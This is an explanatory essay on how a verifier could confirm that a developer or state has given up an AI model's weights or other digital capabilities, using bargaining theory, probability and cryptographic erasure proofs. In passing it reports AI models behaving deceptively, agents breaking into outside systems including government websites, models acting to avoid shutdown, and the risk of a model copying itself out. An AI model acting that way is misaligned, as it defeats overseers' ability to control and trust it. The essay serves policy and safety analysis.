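# Verifying that an actor has given up a dangerous digital capability

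## What it means to give up a digital capability

In arms control, verification means the ways in which parties to an agreement check on one another. The party that makes a claim is called the prover, and the party that needs convincing is called the verifier. A prover may claim that it has surrendered a capability, meaning that it had something dangerous, gave it up, and can no longer use it. States have made such claims about missiles and chemical weapons for decades. An actor could now make the same claim about digital things, such as the files that hold a trained AI model, the specialised chips that run it, or the code of a cyber weapon. Such claims are hard to verify mainly because files and code are copyable, meaning that anyone who has them can easily make an exact duplicate and leave the original unchanged.

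The prover may want verification as much as the verifier does. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a country close to acquiring a decisive surprise-attack weapon might have good reason to renounce it, "if there is any possible way to do so", because a frightened enemy might otherwise strike first. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites the passage in relation to AI, since some policy thinkers expect a state visibly winning an AI race to face the same danger.

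### What a witnessed deletion proves

Take a simple case. A developer has trained a model that a rival considers dangerous. It invites the rival's engineers to a data centre, shows them the drives that hold the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces, and that anyone with enough chips can run), and feeds the drives into a shredder. The engineers go home, and their government asks what they can now vouch for. The developer would like them to vouch for all of the following:

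- The developer destroyed this object.
- No other copy exists.
- The developer cannot rebuild the capability.

What the engineers saw can show only that the object was destroyed, and even then they need to rule out a decoy, because a shredded drive looks the same whether it held the model or a file of zeros. To do that, they would have to run the model from those same drives beforehand and compare its answers with what they already know about it. They could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anything in the file changes. With those precautions, they can be about as sure of the destruction as of any other physical event they watched.

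The claim that no other copy exists is much harder to verify, because ordinary operations produce many copies. Every group of machines that serves the model to customers needs one, backups add more, and training leaves intermediate versions behind. *Model weight preservation*, an essay in the newsletter Meditations on Digital Minds, notes that even a single conversation with a chatbot sometimes runs on hardware in several locations. The developer would need to list every place the weights have ever been, and the rival would need some reason to believe the list is complete. The fingerprint is little help in finding hidden copies, because someone can encrypt a copy or alter a few of its numbers, and the fingerprint will no longer match although the model works as before. Even if inspectors found no copies on the developer's premises, an ally or a contractor could hold one and hand it back later.

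A developer that deletes a model's weights but keeps its code, data, chips and staff may be able to train an equivalent model. The value of the surrender then depends on how long that would take. A rival gains a lot if rebuilding takes five years, but little if it takes five weeks. The developer's claim that no copies remain can also be true while its claim that it cannot rebuild is false, or the reverse. It might destroy every copy as promised and train a replacement within months, or it might lose its chips and staff but still have a copy of the old weights.

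### The parts of an AI capability

Harack and colleagues describe AI models as built from data (the text and other media a model learns from), algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the hardware that runs the calculations). People currently do or guide this work. It produces the model's weights, which are not quite enough to run the model by themselves. *Model weight preservation* notes that when people talk about keeping a model's weights, they usually also mean keeping its architecture and inference code, which specify how the weights fit together and use them to run the model. The architecture and code can also be copied, and are small compared with the weights.

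How copyable the weights are is easy to work out. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the file, and each takes up two bytes. The file is then 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes. Network speeds come in bits, eight to the byte, so the calculation runs:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

A line that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer the model in about 27 minutes at full speed. A line a tenth as fast needs about four and a half hours. Developers can also compress each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality, which shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes and cuts the transfer time on the faster line to under seven minutes. Either version fits on a portable drive.

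Keeping a copy is cheap as well. *Model weight preservation* reports three language models' estimates of the cost of storing the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. All three estimates were below $100 a year, and the models estimated that keeping all the hardware that runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost six to eight orders of magnitude more. Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence, and commercial cloud storage for a file of several terabytes is more likely to cost a few hundred dollars. But even if the estimates were off by a factor of a thousand, storing the weights would still cost far less than keeping the hardware.

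Harack and colleagues judge chips easier to put under verifiable control than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that nobody can duplicate over a network. For the same reason, some proposals would have an actor give up chips and have inspectors count them. Harack and colleagues also call it "extremely difficult" to show credibly that nobody has copied a body of data. The same difficulty applies to model weights, which are a form of data.

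Engineers can teach their know-how to others but cannot forget it on request. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible, and that controls on algorithms would depend on controls on people. A developer that wanted to give up the whole capability would therefore still have the know-how, the one part it cannot destroy.

### Surrender, pause and non-release

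News reports often describe a company as having scrapped a model when it has done much less than give up the capability. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. It still fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users clearly what work it had done, and internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times account that also attributed the decision to safety standards.

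This was non-release, meaning that OpenAI decided not to give outsiders access to the model. A developer that makes this decision still has the weights, so it can continue to study the model, use it internally, or train the next version from it.

Around the same time, OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models after a series of incidents in which its agents got into outside systems, including government websites. A pause stops an activity but leaves the actor with everything it needs to start again. OpenAI's pause was brief. By November the company had resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet, and was releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts. This was less than two months after the company held back the earlier version.

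OpenAI broke no promise, because it had never offered to give anything up. But non-release, a pause and a surrender can look identical from outside while they last. Someone who noticed in October that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale could not have told from that whether OpenAI was still training the model, had stored the weights, or had deleted them. The three differ in what the actor must do to get the capability back. After a non-release it only has to change its mind, after a pause it has to resume the work, and after a real surrender it would have to rebuild the capability.

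### Why possession is easier to prove than its absence

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Harack and colleagues mention in a footnote that the established way to prove you have a nuclear bomb is to set one off. But no single act can prove that a state lacks a capability. The state has to provide many kinds of evidence, and the verifier has to judge whether, taken together, they still leave room for something hidden. Even a credible account of what a known team of researchers is doing doesn't show that no other team exists.

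Negative claims can be proved in principle. One can prove that there is no piano in a house by checking every room. Logicians call this proof by exhaustion, and Harack and colleagues note that verifiers can borrow from it. The method works when there are few places to search and the object is large. But a file that fits on a portable drive could be in any building in any country, so the verifier can never finish searching.

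Even a partial search puts the prover's other secrets at risk. Inspectors who come to a military base to look for one thing will see others, and a state may fear that an adversary will exploit what they learn. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It also makes verification harder, because a state that has given up the model may still turn inspectors away to protect those other secrets, so they cannot conclude from a refusal that it cheated.

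Inspectors start from what the prover has declared, because a declaration makes specific claims they can check, and they look separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They also track resources that exist in known, limited quantities. If a country can account for nearly all the use of its known computing power, little remains for undeclared work, unless it has secretly produced more chips. This method doesn't work for files, because accounting for ninety-nine copies of a model does not reduce the chance that a hundredth exists.

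Cryptography has a precise version of the same asymmetry. A proof of retrievability is a protocol that lets someone who stores a file prove that they still have it without sending the whole file. The owner first encodes the file with an error-correcting code, so that any sufficiently large portion can be used to reconstruct the rest, then cuts it into blocks and registers a fingerprint that covers them all. From time to time, the verifier names some blocks at random. The holder replies with those blocks, or with a short value computed from them in versions that send less data, and the verifier checks the reply against what the owner registered.

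The check works because it samples blocks at random. A holder who has lost 1 percent of the blocks will pass a test of one block 99 times in 100, but a test of 460 blocks only about once in 100, because 0.99^460 is roughly 0.01. Smaller losses are more likely to escape detection, but the error-correcting code can repair them. The protocol doesn't establish that the registered file is the real model, so the decoy problem remains. A developer could register a file of zeros and keep it intact for thirty years. To prevent this, an auditor has to examine the model when the developer registers the fingerprint.

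A proof of retrievability can show that someone has a file because only someone with the file can answer the questions. No counterpart proves that a person does not have a file. Such a proof would need a question that only someone without the file could answer, and for an ordinary file no such question exists, since a person who has the file can ignore it and answer as if it were not there. Failing a retention check does not prove deletion either, because the developer may have lost the weights or may just prefer not to answer. Proofs of secure erasure, in which a device shows that it has overwritten its memory, avoid this problem only by limiting the claim to one device with a known amount of memory.

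### A promise to keep the weights

Some developers have reasons to keep model weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. *Model weight preservation* lists several motives. Models had acted to avoid shutdown, and Anthropic hoped to reduce the resulting safety risk. It also thought that the models' own welfare might matter, and it did not want to lose options permanently.

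A promise to keep a model's weights conflicts with any duty to destroy them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, whom the essay quotes, asks what Anthropic should do if it discovers after deployment that a model is extremely dangerous, for example at constructing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", he argues, because an outsider could steal them or the AI system could copy itself out. He concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise, and that it should not have made the promise at all because such a situation is plausible.

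The essay calls this fairly compelling. One reply is that an ironclad commitment would make it easier to strike deals with misaligned AI systems, which might cooperate in exchange for preservation. The essay answers that probably no one would believe an ironclad commitment, and that one with explicit safety exceptions would likely be more credible. That seems right, and such an exception would make the promise compatible, on paper, with a duty of surrender.

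In practice, preserving models and surrendering them would still conflict. An archive that has to last for the lifetime of a company needs redundant copies, and a later surrender would have to account for every one. On the other hand, if a developer registered fingerprints to prove that it was keeping its models, a verifier would gain a list, otherwise hard to get, of the models the developer held at a time when it had no reason to leave any out.

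## The case that a visible, irreversible act can bind an actor

A verifier that cannot search every building may still have reason to believe that an actor has given up a capability. If the actor publicly does something that makes it unable to break its word, or much worse off if it does, the verifier can rely on the actor's own interests instead of a search. This idea comes from bargaining theory and works well for objects that are expensive to make.

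### How giving up options can help

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that a party to a negotiation can gain strength by giving up options. In one of his examples, the seller of a house knows the buyer would pay up to $20,000, and so has no reason to believe him when he says he will not go above $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

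The forfeit has to be large enough to deter the buyer from paying more. If the bet were only $500, the buyer could pay $19,000, lose the bet and still come out $500 ahead, and the seller would know that. The bet also has to be hard to cancel. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A cancellable contract therefore binds less firmly than an irreversible act.

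The house buyer wants a lower price from the seller, whereas a state that surrenders a weapon wants to reassure its rival. Schelling applied the same reasoning to both. He noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a company that no court could hold to its debts. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. Both would gain if the prisoner could promise not to identify him, but the prisoner would have no reason to keep that promise once free. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to commit some disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, so that each can expose the other.

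A state that is close to acquiring a decisive surprise-attack weapon, and has to fear that its enemy will strike first, is in much the same position as the prisoner. Schelling discussed this case alongside a game in which only one player is tempted to exploit the other's trust. A binding promise from that player alone is enough to make both better off. The state would likewise gain by renouncing the weapon, even if it got nothing else in return.

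### Why a bare promise fails

Acquiring the weapon would remove much of the state's reason to keep a promise never to use it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how it can lead to war. Two sides divide something valuable year after year, and one of them is weak now but will soon be strong. The other side could fight now and secure a good share. To prevent this, the weaker side has to promise it at least as much in later years. Once the balance of power has shifted, though, the side that was weaker can get away with giving less, and if the shift is large and fast enough it "is certain to want to renege". Its opponent foresees this and fights before the shift happens.

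The size of the shift matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the two sides divide 100 units a year for ten years, and the side that is strong today could secure 40 a year by fighting, or 400 in total. After the shift, its opponent will concede only 10 a year. Even if the opponent hands over all 100 units in the first year, peace is worth only 100 + 9 × 10 = 190, so fighting is the better choice. If the shift were smaller and the opponent still had to concede 35 a year, peace could be worth as much as 100 + 9 × 35 = 415, and the two sides could settle without trusting each other.

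Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain how Powell's argument extends to surprise attack. When striking first brings a large advantage, a side that holds back lets that advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large, rapid shift in power. The threshold state may sincerely intend never to strike, but that intention may change, so its enemy can't rely on it. Unlike a promise, actually giving up the capability solves the problem, because it prevents the shift in power.

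### Tying hands and sinking costs

Anyone can make a promise, so an actor that wants to be believed usually has to accept a loss or the risk of one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a state's leaders can do this. They can tie their hands, so that they suffer later only if they fail to follow through. In the paper's model, a domestic audience punishes leaders who back down. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, and bear that expense whatever happens next.

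Fearon was writing about threats and commitments in foreign policy, but his distinction between tying hands and sinking costs also applies to giving up a capability. A developer ties its hands when it signs a declaration that carries heavy penalties if false, and sinks a cost when it shreds a warehouse full of chips it could have sold.

Tying one's hands persuades a rival only if someone would detect a breach. Schelling argued, in the case of disarmament, that even guaranteed punishment cannot enforce a promise if nobody can detect cheating. Sunk costs have a different weakness. A developer that destroys a billion dollars' worth of hardware shows that it values its rival's trust at a billion dollars or more, but a developer that plans to exploit that trust may value it just as highly.

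Destroying the only means of doing something binds an actor more strongly than monitoring or the threat of penalties. An army that has burned the only bridge behind it cannot retreat, even if it later wants to, and nobody has to watch or threaten it. Advocates of witnessed surrender hope for the same effect.

### Four conditions for an act to bind

For an act of surrender to commit the actor in this way, it has to meet four conditions:

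- The verifier can observe the act.
- The actor cannot reverse it.
- It covers everything the actor holds.
- It costs a cheat more than cheating gains.

An actor that gives up options in secret loses flexibility and gains nothing, because its rival doesn't know. But a rival often cannot see what it cares about, and Schelling observed that people then tie the bargain to something related that they can see. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot, for instance, may have to make payment depend on whether the candidate wins, since he cannot check how the voter voted. Witnessed deletion is a bargain of this kind, because the rival wants the capability gone but can only see storage media being shredded.

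The act must be irreversible, which rules out locked storage and safekeeping by a friendly third party. Schelling gave the example of two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes. They may have to destroy the island's usefulness, because otherwise either could occupy it later.

Inspectors in cases such as South Africa, Iraq and Northern Ireland spent years trying to establish coverage, meaning that nothing had been held back. An army that burns its bridge but has hidden boats has not committed itself, because it can still retreat. If a verifier could confirm coverage directly, it would not need to consider what a cheat would lose by the act, since an actor that has irreversibly destroyed everything has no way to cheat. Usually it cannot, so it has to ask whether a cheat would have gone through with the act.

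### How much doubt a rival can accept

A rival does not need certainty before it responds to a surrender. Suppose it has to choose between restraint and racing to build the capability itself, and values the outcomes as follows:

| The rival's choice | The capability is gone | The actor kept it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restraint | +2 | −18 |
| Racing | −2 | −2 |

Racing costs the rival 2 in either case, because it spends money and takes risks that it would rather avoid. Restraint is a little better than that if the surrender was real, and disastrous if it was fake. Let *p* be the probability, in the rival's judgement, that the actor kept the capability. The expected value of restraint is then:

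2 × (1 − *p*) − 18 × *p* = 2 − 20*p*

This is greater than −2 only when *p* is below 0.2. The rival therefore restrains itself if it thinks the chance that the actor has kept the capability is below 20 percent, and races if it thinks the chance is higher.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the rival would lose 98 instead of 18 from a fake surrender, it can accept only a 4 percent chance of one. If racing is very dangerous, so that the rival would lose 8 from it instead of 2, and the other numbers keep their original values, the rival can accept a chance of up to 50 percent. A state therefore needs much stronger proof when a capability threatens its survival than when it threatens its market share, but it can accept weaker proof when it fears the race itself.

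Real governments have no table of payoffs to consult. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The 20 percent in the example is equally a judgement, since it follows from numbers that officials would argue over.

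### When the act separates honest actors from cheats

The rival should lower its estimate of *p* after watching a surrender only if honest actors are more willing than cheats to perform it. If both are equally willing, the surrender doesn't help the rival tell them apart. Game theorists call an act "separating" when honest actors perform it and cheats do not.

A cheat decides whether to stage a fake surrender by comparing it with an open refusal. Let *R* be what the rival's restraint is worth to the cheat, and *L* what the cheat loses because it can no longer use the capability openly. Let *C* be the cost of obtaining and hiding a spare, *q* the chance that someone exposes the fraud, and *F* the penalty if that happens. The fake does not pay, and the act separates, when:

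*C* + *qF* > *R* − *L*

Suppose a cheat gains 10 units from its rival's restraint but loses 3 because it can no longer use the capability openly. Faking the surrender must then bring further losses of more than 7 units to deter the cheat. A cheat that cannot profit from faking might still surrender honestly, if it values the rival's restraint more than the whole capability. Otherwise it will refuse. Any surrender the rival sees is therefore real.

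For a warhead, the condition can hold even without much policing. An actor that cheats by destroying one warhead in front of witnesses and keeping another has to pay for the second, which requires scarce nuclear material, a plant to process it and skilled workers. If the second warhead costs 8 units, the actor loses money by cheating even if nobody would ever discover it.

But this cost deters only a cheat that has not yet built the spare. A state that hid one years ago has already paid for it, and a state with a thousand warheads can destroy one without much sacrifice. In these cases the verifier needs records of how much material the state produced and where it all went. Expense helps here too, because large plants and scarce materials tend to leave traces.

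For a file, *C* is close to zero because files are so easy to copy and store. The whole deterrent then has to come from the expected penalty, *qF*. If the cheat faces a 5 percent chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed 140 units, since 0.05 × 140 = 7. That is fourteen times what the rival's restraint was worth to the cheat. Raising the chance of exposure to 50 percent cuts the required penalty to 14, so better detection may deter cheating more than harsher punishment that few courts or treaties could impose.

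Public deletion can even harm an honest developer more than a cheat, because the honest developer loses a model it spent heavily to train and the cheat loses only one copy. The developers most willing to shred their drives in front of witnesses may therefore be those with another copy elsewhere.

### What a required act still achieves

Laws and treaties could require developers to delete dangerous models in front of witnesses, even if the deletion proves little. A required deletion reveals less about a developer's intentions than a voluntary one, because cheats have to do it too, but it can still change what happens afterwards.

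A public surrender puts leaders on record. A minister or chief executive who has announced on camera that the model is gone will find it awkward to announce a year later that it is back. Schelling noted that a pledge of reputation works only when outsiders can see both the pledge and the outcome. The pledge can therefore deter uses that other people would notice, but not the keeping of a copy that stays hidden.

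The act also creates legal liability. A developer that holds a spare copy may be breaking no rule until it signs a statement that no copies remain. After that, the copy is evidence of a false declaration, and the officer who signed may be personally answerable. Regulators can also penalize conduct that is harmless in itself but easier to detect than secret use. Schelling recommended attaching threats to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. Regulators could similarly penalize keeping undeclared backups, whether or not anyone runs them.

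Deletion also involves insiders, because engineers have to find the copies, wipe the drives and sign the logs. Any who know that a copy was kept may talk. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others. If twenty people know, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent a year. If three know, it is about 6 percent. A cheat will therefore involve as few people as possible, which is easier with a file than with a warhead because one person can copy a file. Running a large model in secret takes more people than storing it, so insiders are more likely to expose the use of a hidden copy than its existence.

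Finally, the act ends open use of the capability. A company that claims to have deleted a model cannot sell access to it, publish results from it or show it to investors. Losing open use removes most of a commercial product's value, so *L* is large and the company gains less from a fake surrender. An intelligence agency that holds a cyber weapon never planned to use it openly, so it gives up almost nothing by claiming to have destroyed it. A required act therefore restrains companies the most and has the least effect on the secretive state bodies that a rival is likely to fear most.

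### Why an honest actor might refuse

A binding act is dangerous for the actor because a state that destroys its capability cannot undo the mistake if its rival then races ahead. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models an arms race in which each side would almost certainly prefer that neither acquire new weapons, but also prefers to acquire them if it thinks the other side will. Two states in this position that both want restraint may each wait for the other to go first.

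A state that expects to win the race may not want restraint. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would warn each other of large AI training runs. A country that is behind might welcome it, but a country that expects its small lead to become lasting and decisive would have no incentive to join. He argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. This also limits Schelling's argument, in which the threshold state surrenders because it fears an attack before its weapon is ready. A state that thinks it can finish the weapon in secret or survive the attack has less reason to surrender.

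Another reason to refuse inspections applies even to an actor with nothing to hide. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a large armed power that must decide whether to attack a small state that may have acquired advanced weapons. In the model, inspectors never make mistakes and inspections cost very little, so a state that refuses them must have a strategic reason. The large power knows whether it is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist, but the small state does not. Doves don't want to attack and hawks do, whatever weapons the small state has. Opportunists would attack an unarmed state, but a sufficient risk that it is armed deters them.

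Suppose the small state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the large power is a dove, 50 percent an opportunist and 20 percent a hawk. If it lets in inspectors and they confirm that it is unarmed, both the opportunist and the hawk will attack, so the chance of war is 70 percent. If it keeps the inspectors out, some opportunists will hold back, and the chance falls to somewhere between 20 and 70 percent. The large power would like to promise not to attack an honest state that turns out to be defenceless. But it can't commit to this promise either, since an opportunist will want to break it as soon as the inspectors report.

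Armed states may also hide their weapons. In the model, a few small states are reckless enough that they might pass weapons to terrorists, and a state that reveals its weapons risks looking like one of them. In one possible outcome, neither armed nor unarmed states reveal anything, so the large power learns nothing from a refusal. Baliga and Sjöström mention Saddam Hussein, who had no such weapons by the late 1990s but refused to remove the doubt for fear of inviting attack.

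They also show that doubt can sometimes leave both sides better off. A small state protected by doubt has less reason to buy real weapons, so the large power faces fewer armed states. But the large power gains nothing by tolerating ambiguity if weapons are so expensive that the small state would not buy them even after an inspection. The small state can also lose from ambiguity, because some opportunists will gamble and attack a state that is in fact armed.

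The problem gets worse when a state has more than one adversary. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, models a country with one adversary that would attack if it were weak and another that would strike pre-emptively if it were becoming strong. Publicly giving up a capability would reassure the second adversary but tempt the first to attack. Whether ambiguity is better depends on how hawkish each adversary is and how good its intelligence is.

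These models show that an honest actor may need something in return before it allows inspection, but they do not show that surrender is always unwise. A state that gives up one AI model may still have armed forces and allies, so proof that the model is gone need not leave it defenceless. Because the danger comes partly from what the verifier might do with that knowledge, an agreement can also bind the verifier, for example by requiring both sides to surrender their capabilities at the same time.

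### Surrender in stages

Schelling suggested dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does too, whoever pays first risks being the only one to pay. If they split the sum into a hundred instalments and take turns, neither ever risks more than $10,000, and each payment gives the other person a reason to continue. Harack and colleagues likewise include gradual implementation among their best practices for verifying AI agreements.

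Two states could give up AI chips in this way, each destroying a batch while the other's inspectors watch. They could also destroy each pair of batches simultaneously, so that neither has to go first. If that is impractical, they could use an arrangement Schelling noted, in which people who do not trust each other let a third person whom both trust hold the stakes. This works better for chips than for files, since the third party could copy a file.

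Staging is weaker near the end. Each side keeps its word partly because it would lose the remaining stages by cheating, and at the last stage none remain. A hidden reserve that would make little difference when declared stocks are large could also be decisive when they are small. Schelling illustrated this with a country that needs to have 100 missiles left after a first strike, where each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker would need more than 2,400 missiles against a force of 800, but only slightly more than 200 against a force of 200. The parties might therefore make the last batches smaller, inspect them more closely, or agree to stop before they reach zero.

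The method also requires something that an actor can give up in parts. Each batch of chips that a state destroys leaves it with less computing power, so its rival gains a little at every stage. A developer that has deleted all but one copy of a model, however, can still do everything it could do before, so its rival gains nothing from the early deletions and the whole bargain depends on the last copy.

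## The case that no one can prove the last copy is gone

A witnessed deletion looks the same whether or not the developer has another copy elsewhere. A sceptic can therefore argue, correctly, that it should not change a rival's belief about hidden copies. A short calculation shows what this argument does not settle.

### How different checks change a rival's suspicion

Suppose a developer is about to shred its drives in front of witnesses, and a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it has hidden a copy. Imagine 1,000 developers in this position, 300 of whom have hidden one. After all 1,000 shred their drives, those 300 still have a copy, so the rival should still put the chance at 30 percent.

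Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers have kept a hidden copy, and inspectors carry out a search that would find such a copy one time in five. The search exposes 60 of the 300. Of the 940 developers who pass, 240 have a copy, or about 25.5 percent. If the inspectors had records good enough to expose nine in ten of those with a copy, they would catch 270. Of the 730 developers who passed, 30 would have a copy, or about 4 percent.

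Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers. Let *p* be the chance the rival first assigned to a hidden copy, and *d* the chance that a check would find a copy if there were one. If the check finds nothing, the new chance is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Watching a deletion cannot reveal a copy somewhere else, so *d* is zero and the result is simply *p*.

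| Check | Chance of finding a copy that exists | Rival's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Witnessed deletion | 0% | 30% |
| Weak search | 20% | 25.5% |
| Thorough accounting | 90% | 4.1% |

A rival with moderate stakes does not need proof that the last copy is gone, though the sceptic is right that nobody can provide it. The rival in the earlier example would restrain itself if it put the chance of a hidden copy below 20 percent. The weak search doesn't lower its estimate that far, but the accounting easily does. A check that would find a copy about 42 percent of the time, if one existed, would be just enough.

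A more suspicious rival is harder to satisfy. The same accounting lowers a rival's estimate of the chance of a fake from 60 percent to 13 percent, but a rival that starts at 90 percent still ends at 47 percent. Higher stakes also make the task harder, because a rival that can accept only a 4 percent chance of a fake would reject the 4.1 percent in the table.

The calculation assumes that cheats are as willing as honest developers to take part in the ceremony. If one cheat in ten stayed away, 270 of the 970 developers who took part would have a copy, and the rival's suspicion would fall only to about 28 percent.

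Repeating a weak search adds little assurance when inspectors search the same buildings by the same methods. Three searches would bring the rival's suspicion down to 18 percent if each had an independent one-in-five chance of finding the copy. But these searches are not independent. A developer that knows where the inspectors look will put the copy somewhere else, and the third search will then miss it for the same reason as the first. The rival should therefore base its estimate on the chance of finding a copy hidden by someone who knows the search plan.

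Good accounting would require records from before the developer had any reason to cheat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one possible way to keep them. The verifier stores cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic into and out of a group of AI machines. The verifier can later pick any fingerprint, and the developer has to produce the prompts and answers that made up that stretch of traffic. A separate facility then reproduces the traffic exactly and checks whether its fingerprint matches the stored one.

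Such a record is meant to catch hidden computing work, but it could also make it harder to send out a model's weights disguised as ordinary answers. It would not reveal copies taken before recording began or carried out on a portable drive. Other methods could cover some of these gaps. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested. The nine-in-ten figure is therefore a goal, and nobody has measured a system that achieves it.

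### Filling a memory so that nothing else fits

Cryptographers have a better answer to the narrower question of whether one particular device still holds its old data. Because the device cannot directly prove that a file is absent, it instead proves that other data fills its memory. Perito and Tsudik introduced this method, called a proof of secure erasure, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). They designed it for cheap wireless sensors that might be infected with malicious software. Instead of trying to detect an infection, they wanted to be sure that none was left before they installed new code.

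In the simplest version, the verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device writes them over everything it has stored, then sends them all back. If they match, the verifier concludes that the memory had no room for anything else.

A device that keeps some old data has too little space left for all the random bits. It can't compress them, because random data has no pattern, so it has to guess the bits it didn't store. A device that keeps *b* bits of old data can pass with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵇ. For 100 bits, that is less than one in 10³⁰. This limit doesn't depend on how sophisticated the malicious software is or how fast the device can calculate.

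Sending all the random bits back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik have the device reply with a keyed checksum, a short fingerprint of the bits. The device cannot start computing it without a secret key. The last bits the verifier sends serve as that key, so the device needs to have stored all the earlier ones. With an ordinary hash, which needs no key, the device could cheat by computing the fingerprint as the bits arrive and throwing them away.

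The protocol works only under these conditions:

- The verifier knows how much writable memory the device has.
- Nobody has altered the hardware, for example by adding a memory chip.
- A small read-only part of the memory holds the program that carries out the protocol.
- The device gets no help from any other machine while the protocol runs.

Perito and Tsudik tested their method on a MicaZ sensor, which has about 644 kilobytes of memory to fill. Sending the random data by radio took about 59 seconds, and computing the checksum took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method. Even this small device had several kinds of memory. The random data cannot occupy the working memory that the protocol needs while it runs, so Perito and Tsudik proposed including that memory's contents in the checksum.

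### Checking a sample of the memory

The verifier can save more time by checking only some blocks of the memory, chosen at random after the device has filled it. The arithmetic is the same as for a proof of retrievability, except that the file is random data the verifier has just sent solely to take up space.

Suppose a device keeps back 1 percent of its memory for old data, and the verifier asks for 500 random blocks. Each request has a 99 percent chance of missing the part where the random data is absent. The device passes all 500 checks with probability:

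0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7 percent

Perito and Tsudik give a similar example with 512 checks of a memory divided into 5,120 blocks. They print a detection rate of 99.94 percent, but their formula gives about 99.4 percent. The device would escape detection about six times in a thousand, ten times as often as the printed figure implies.

The less data a device might be hiding, the more checks the verifier needs to detect it. A device that keeps back 0.1 percent of its memory passes 500 checks about 61 percent of the time. This is a serious weakness when the verifier is looking for a few kilobytes of malicious code, but it matters less for a large AI model, which needs hundreds of gigabytes.

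### Making the device generate its own filling

The verifier still has to send as much data as the device can hold. *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) describes a way to shorten this message, using functions that have a short description but need a lot of memory to compute. The verifier sends a short random value, which the device uses to produce a large table that fills its memory.

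Each entry in the table, called a label, is a hash of its position and some labels the device has already computed. The verifier asks for a few labels and expects quick answers. An honest device can look them up, but one that discarded some labels to make room for old data has to recompute them, which may require other labels it has also discarded.

The security proof uses a puzzle called a pebbling game. The player has a limited supply of pebbles and a diagram of points joined by arrows. A pebble on a point represents a label in memory. The player may place a pebble on a point only when every point with an arrow leading to it already has one, but may remove and reuse pebbles at any time. With a suitable diagram, a player with too few pebbles has to repeat so many moves that the answers come too late.

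A proof of erasure of this kind proves that a device used a lot of memory. *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders* treats proofs of secure erasure as mostly equivalent to memory-hard functions, which are calculations designed to need a lot of memory. The old data plays no part in the calculation, so the verifier does not need to know what it was and learns nothing about where else it might be stored.

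### Keeping outside helpers away

A device could defeat all these protocols by passing the verifier's messages to another machine. That machine would store the random data, compute the correct replies and send them back, while the device kept its old files. Early protocols relied on the assumption that the device was isolated. Isolating a wireless sensor meant jamming its radio or putting it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks signals.

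Some restriction on helpers is unavoidable. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) proves that, under standard assumptions, no protocol can guarantee erasure against an attacker who may be right next to the verifier. A secure protocol does exist if the attacker must stay some minimum distance away, however small.

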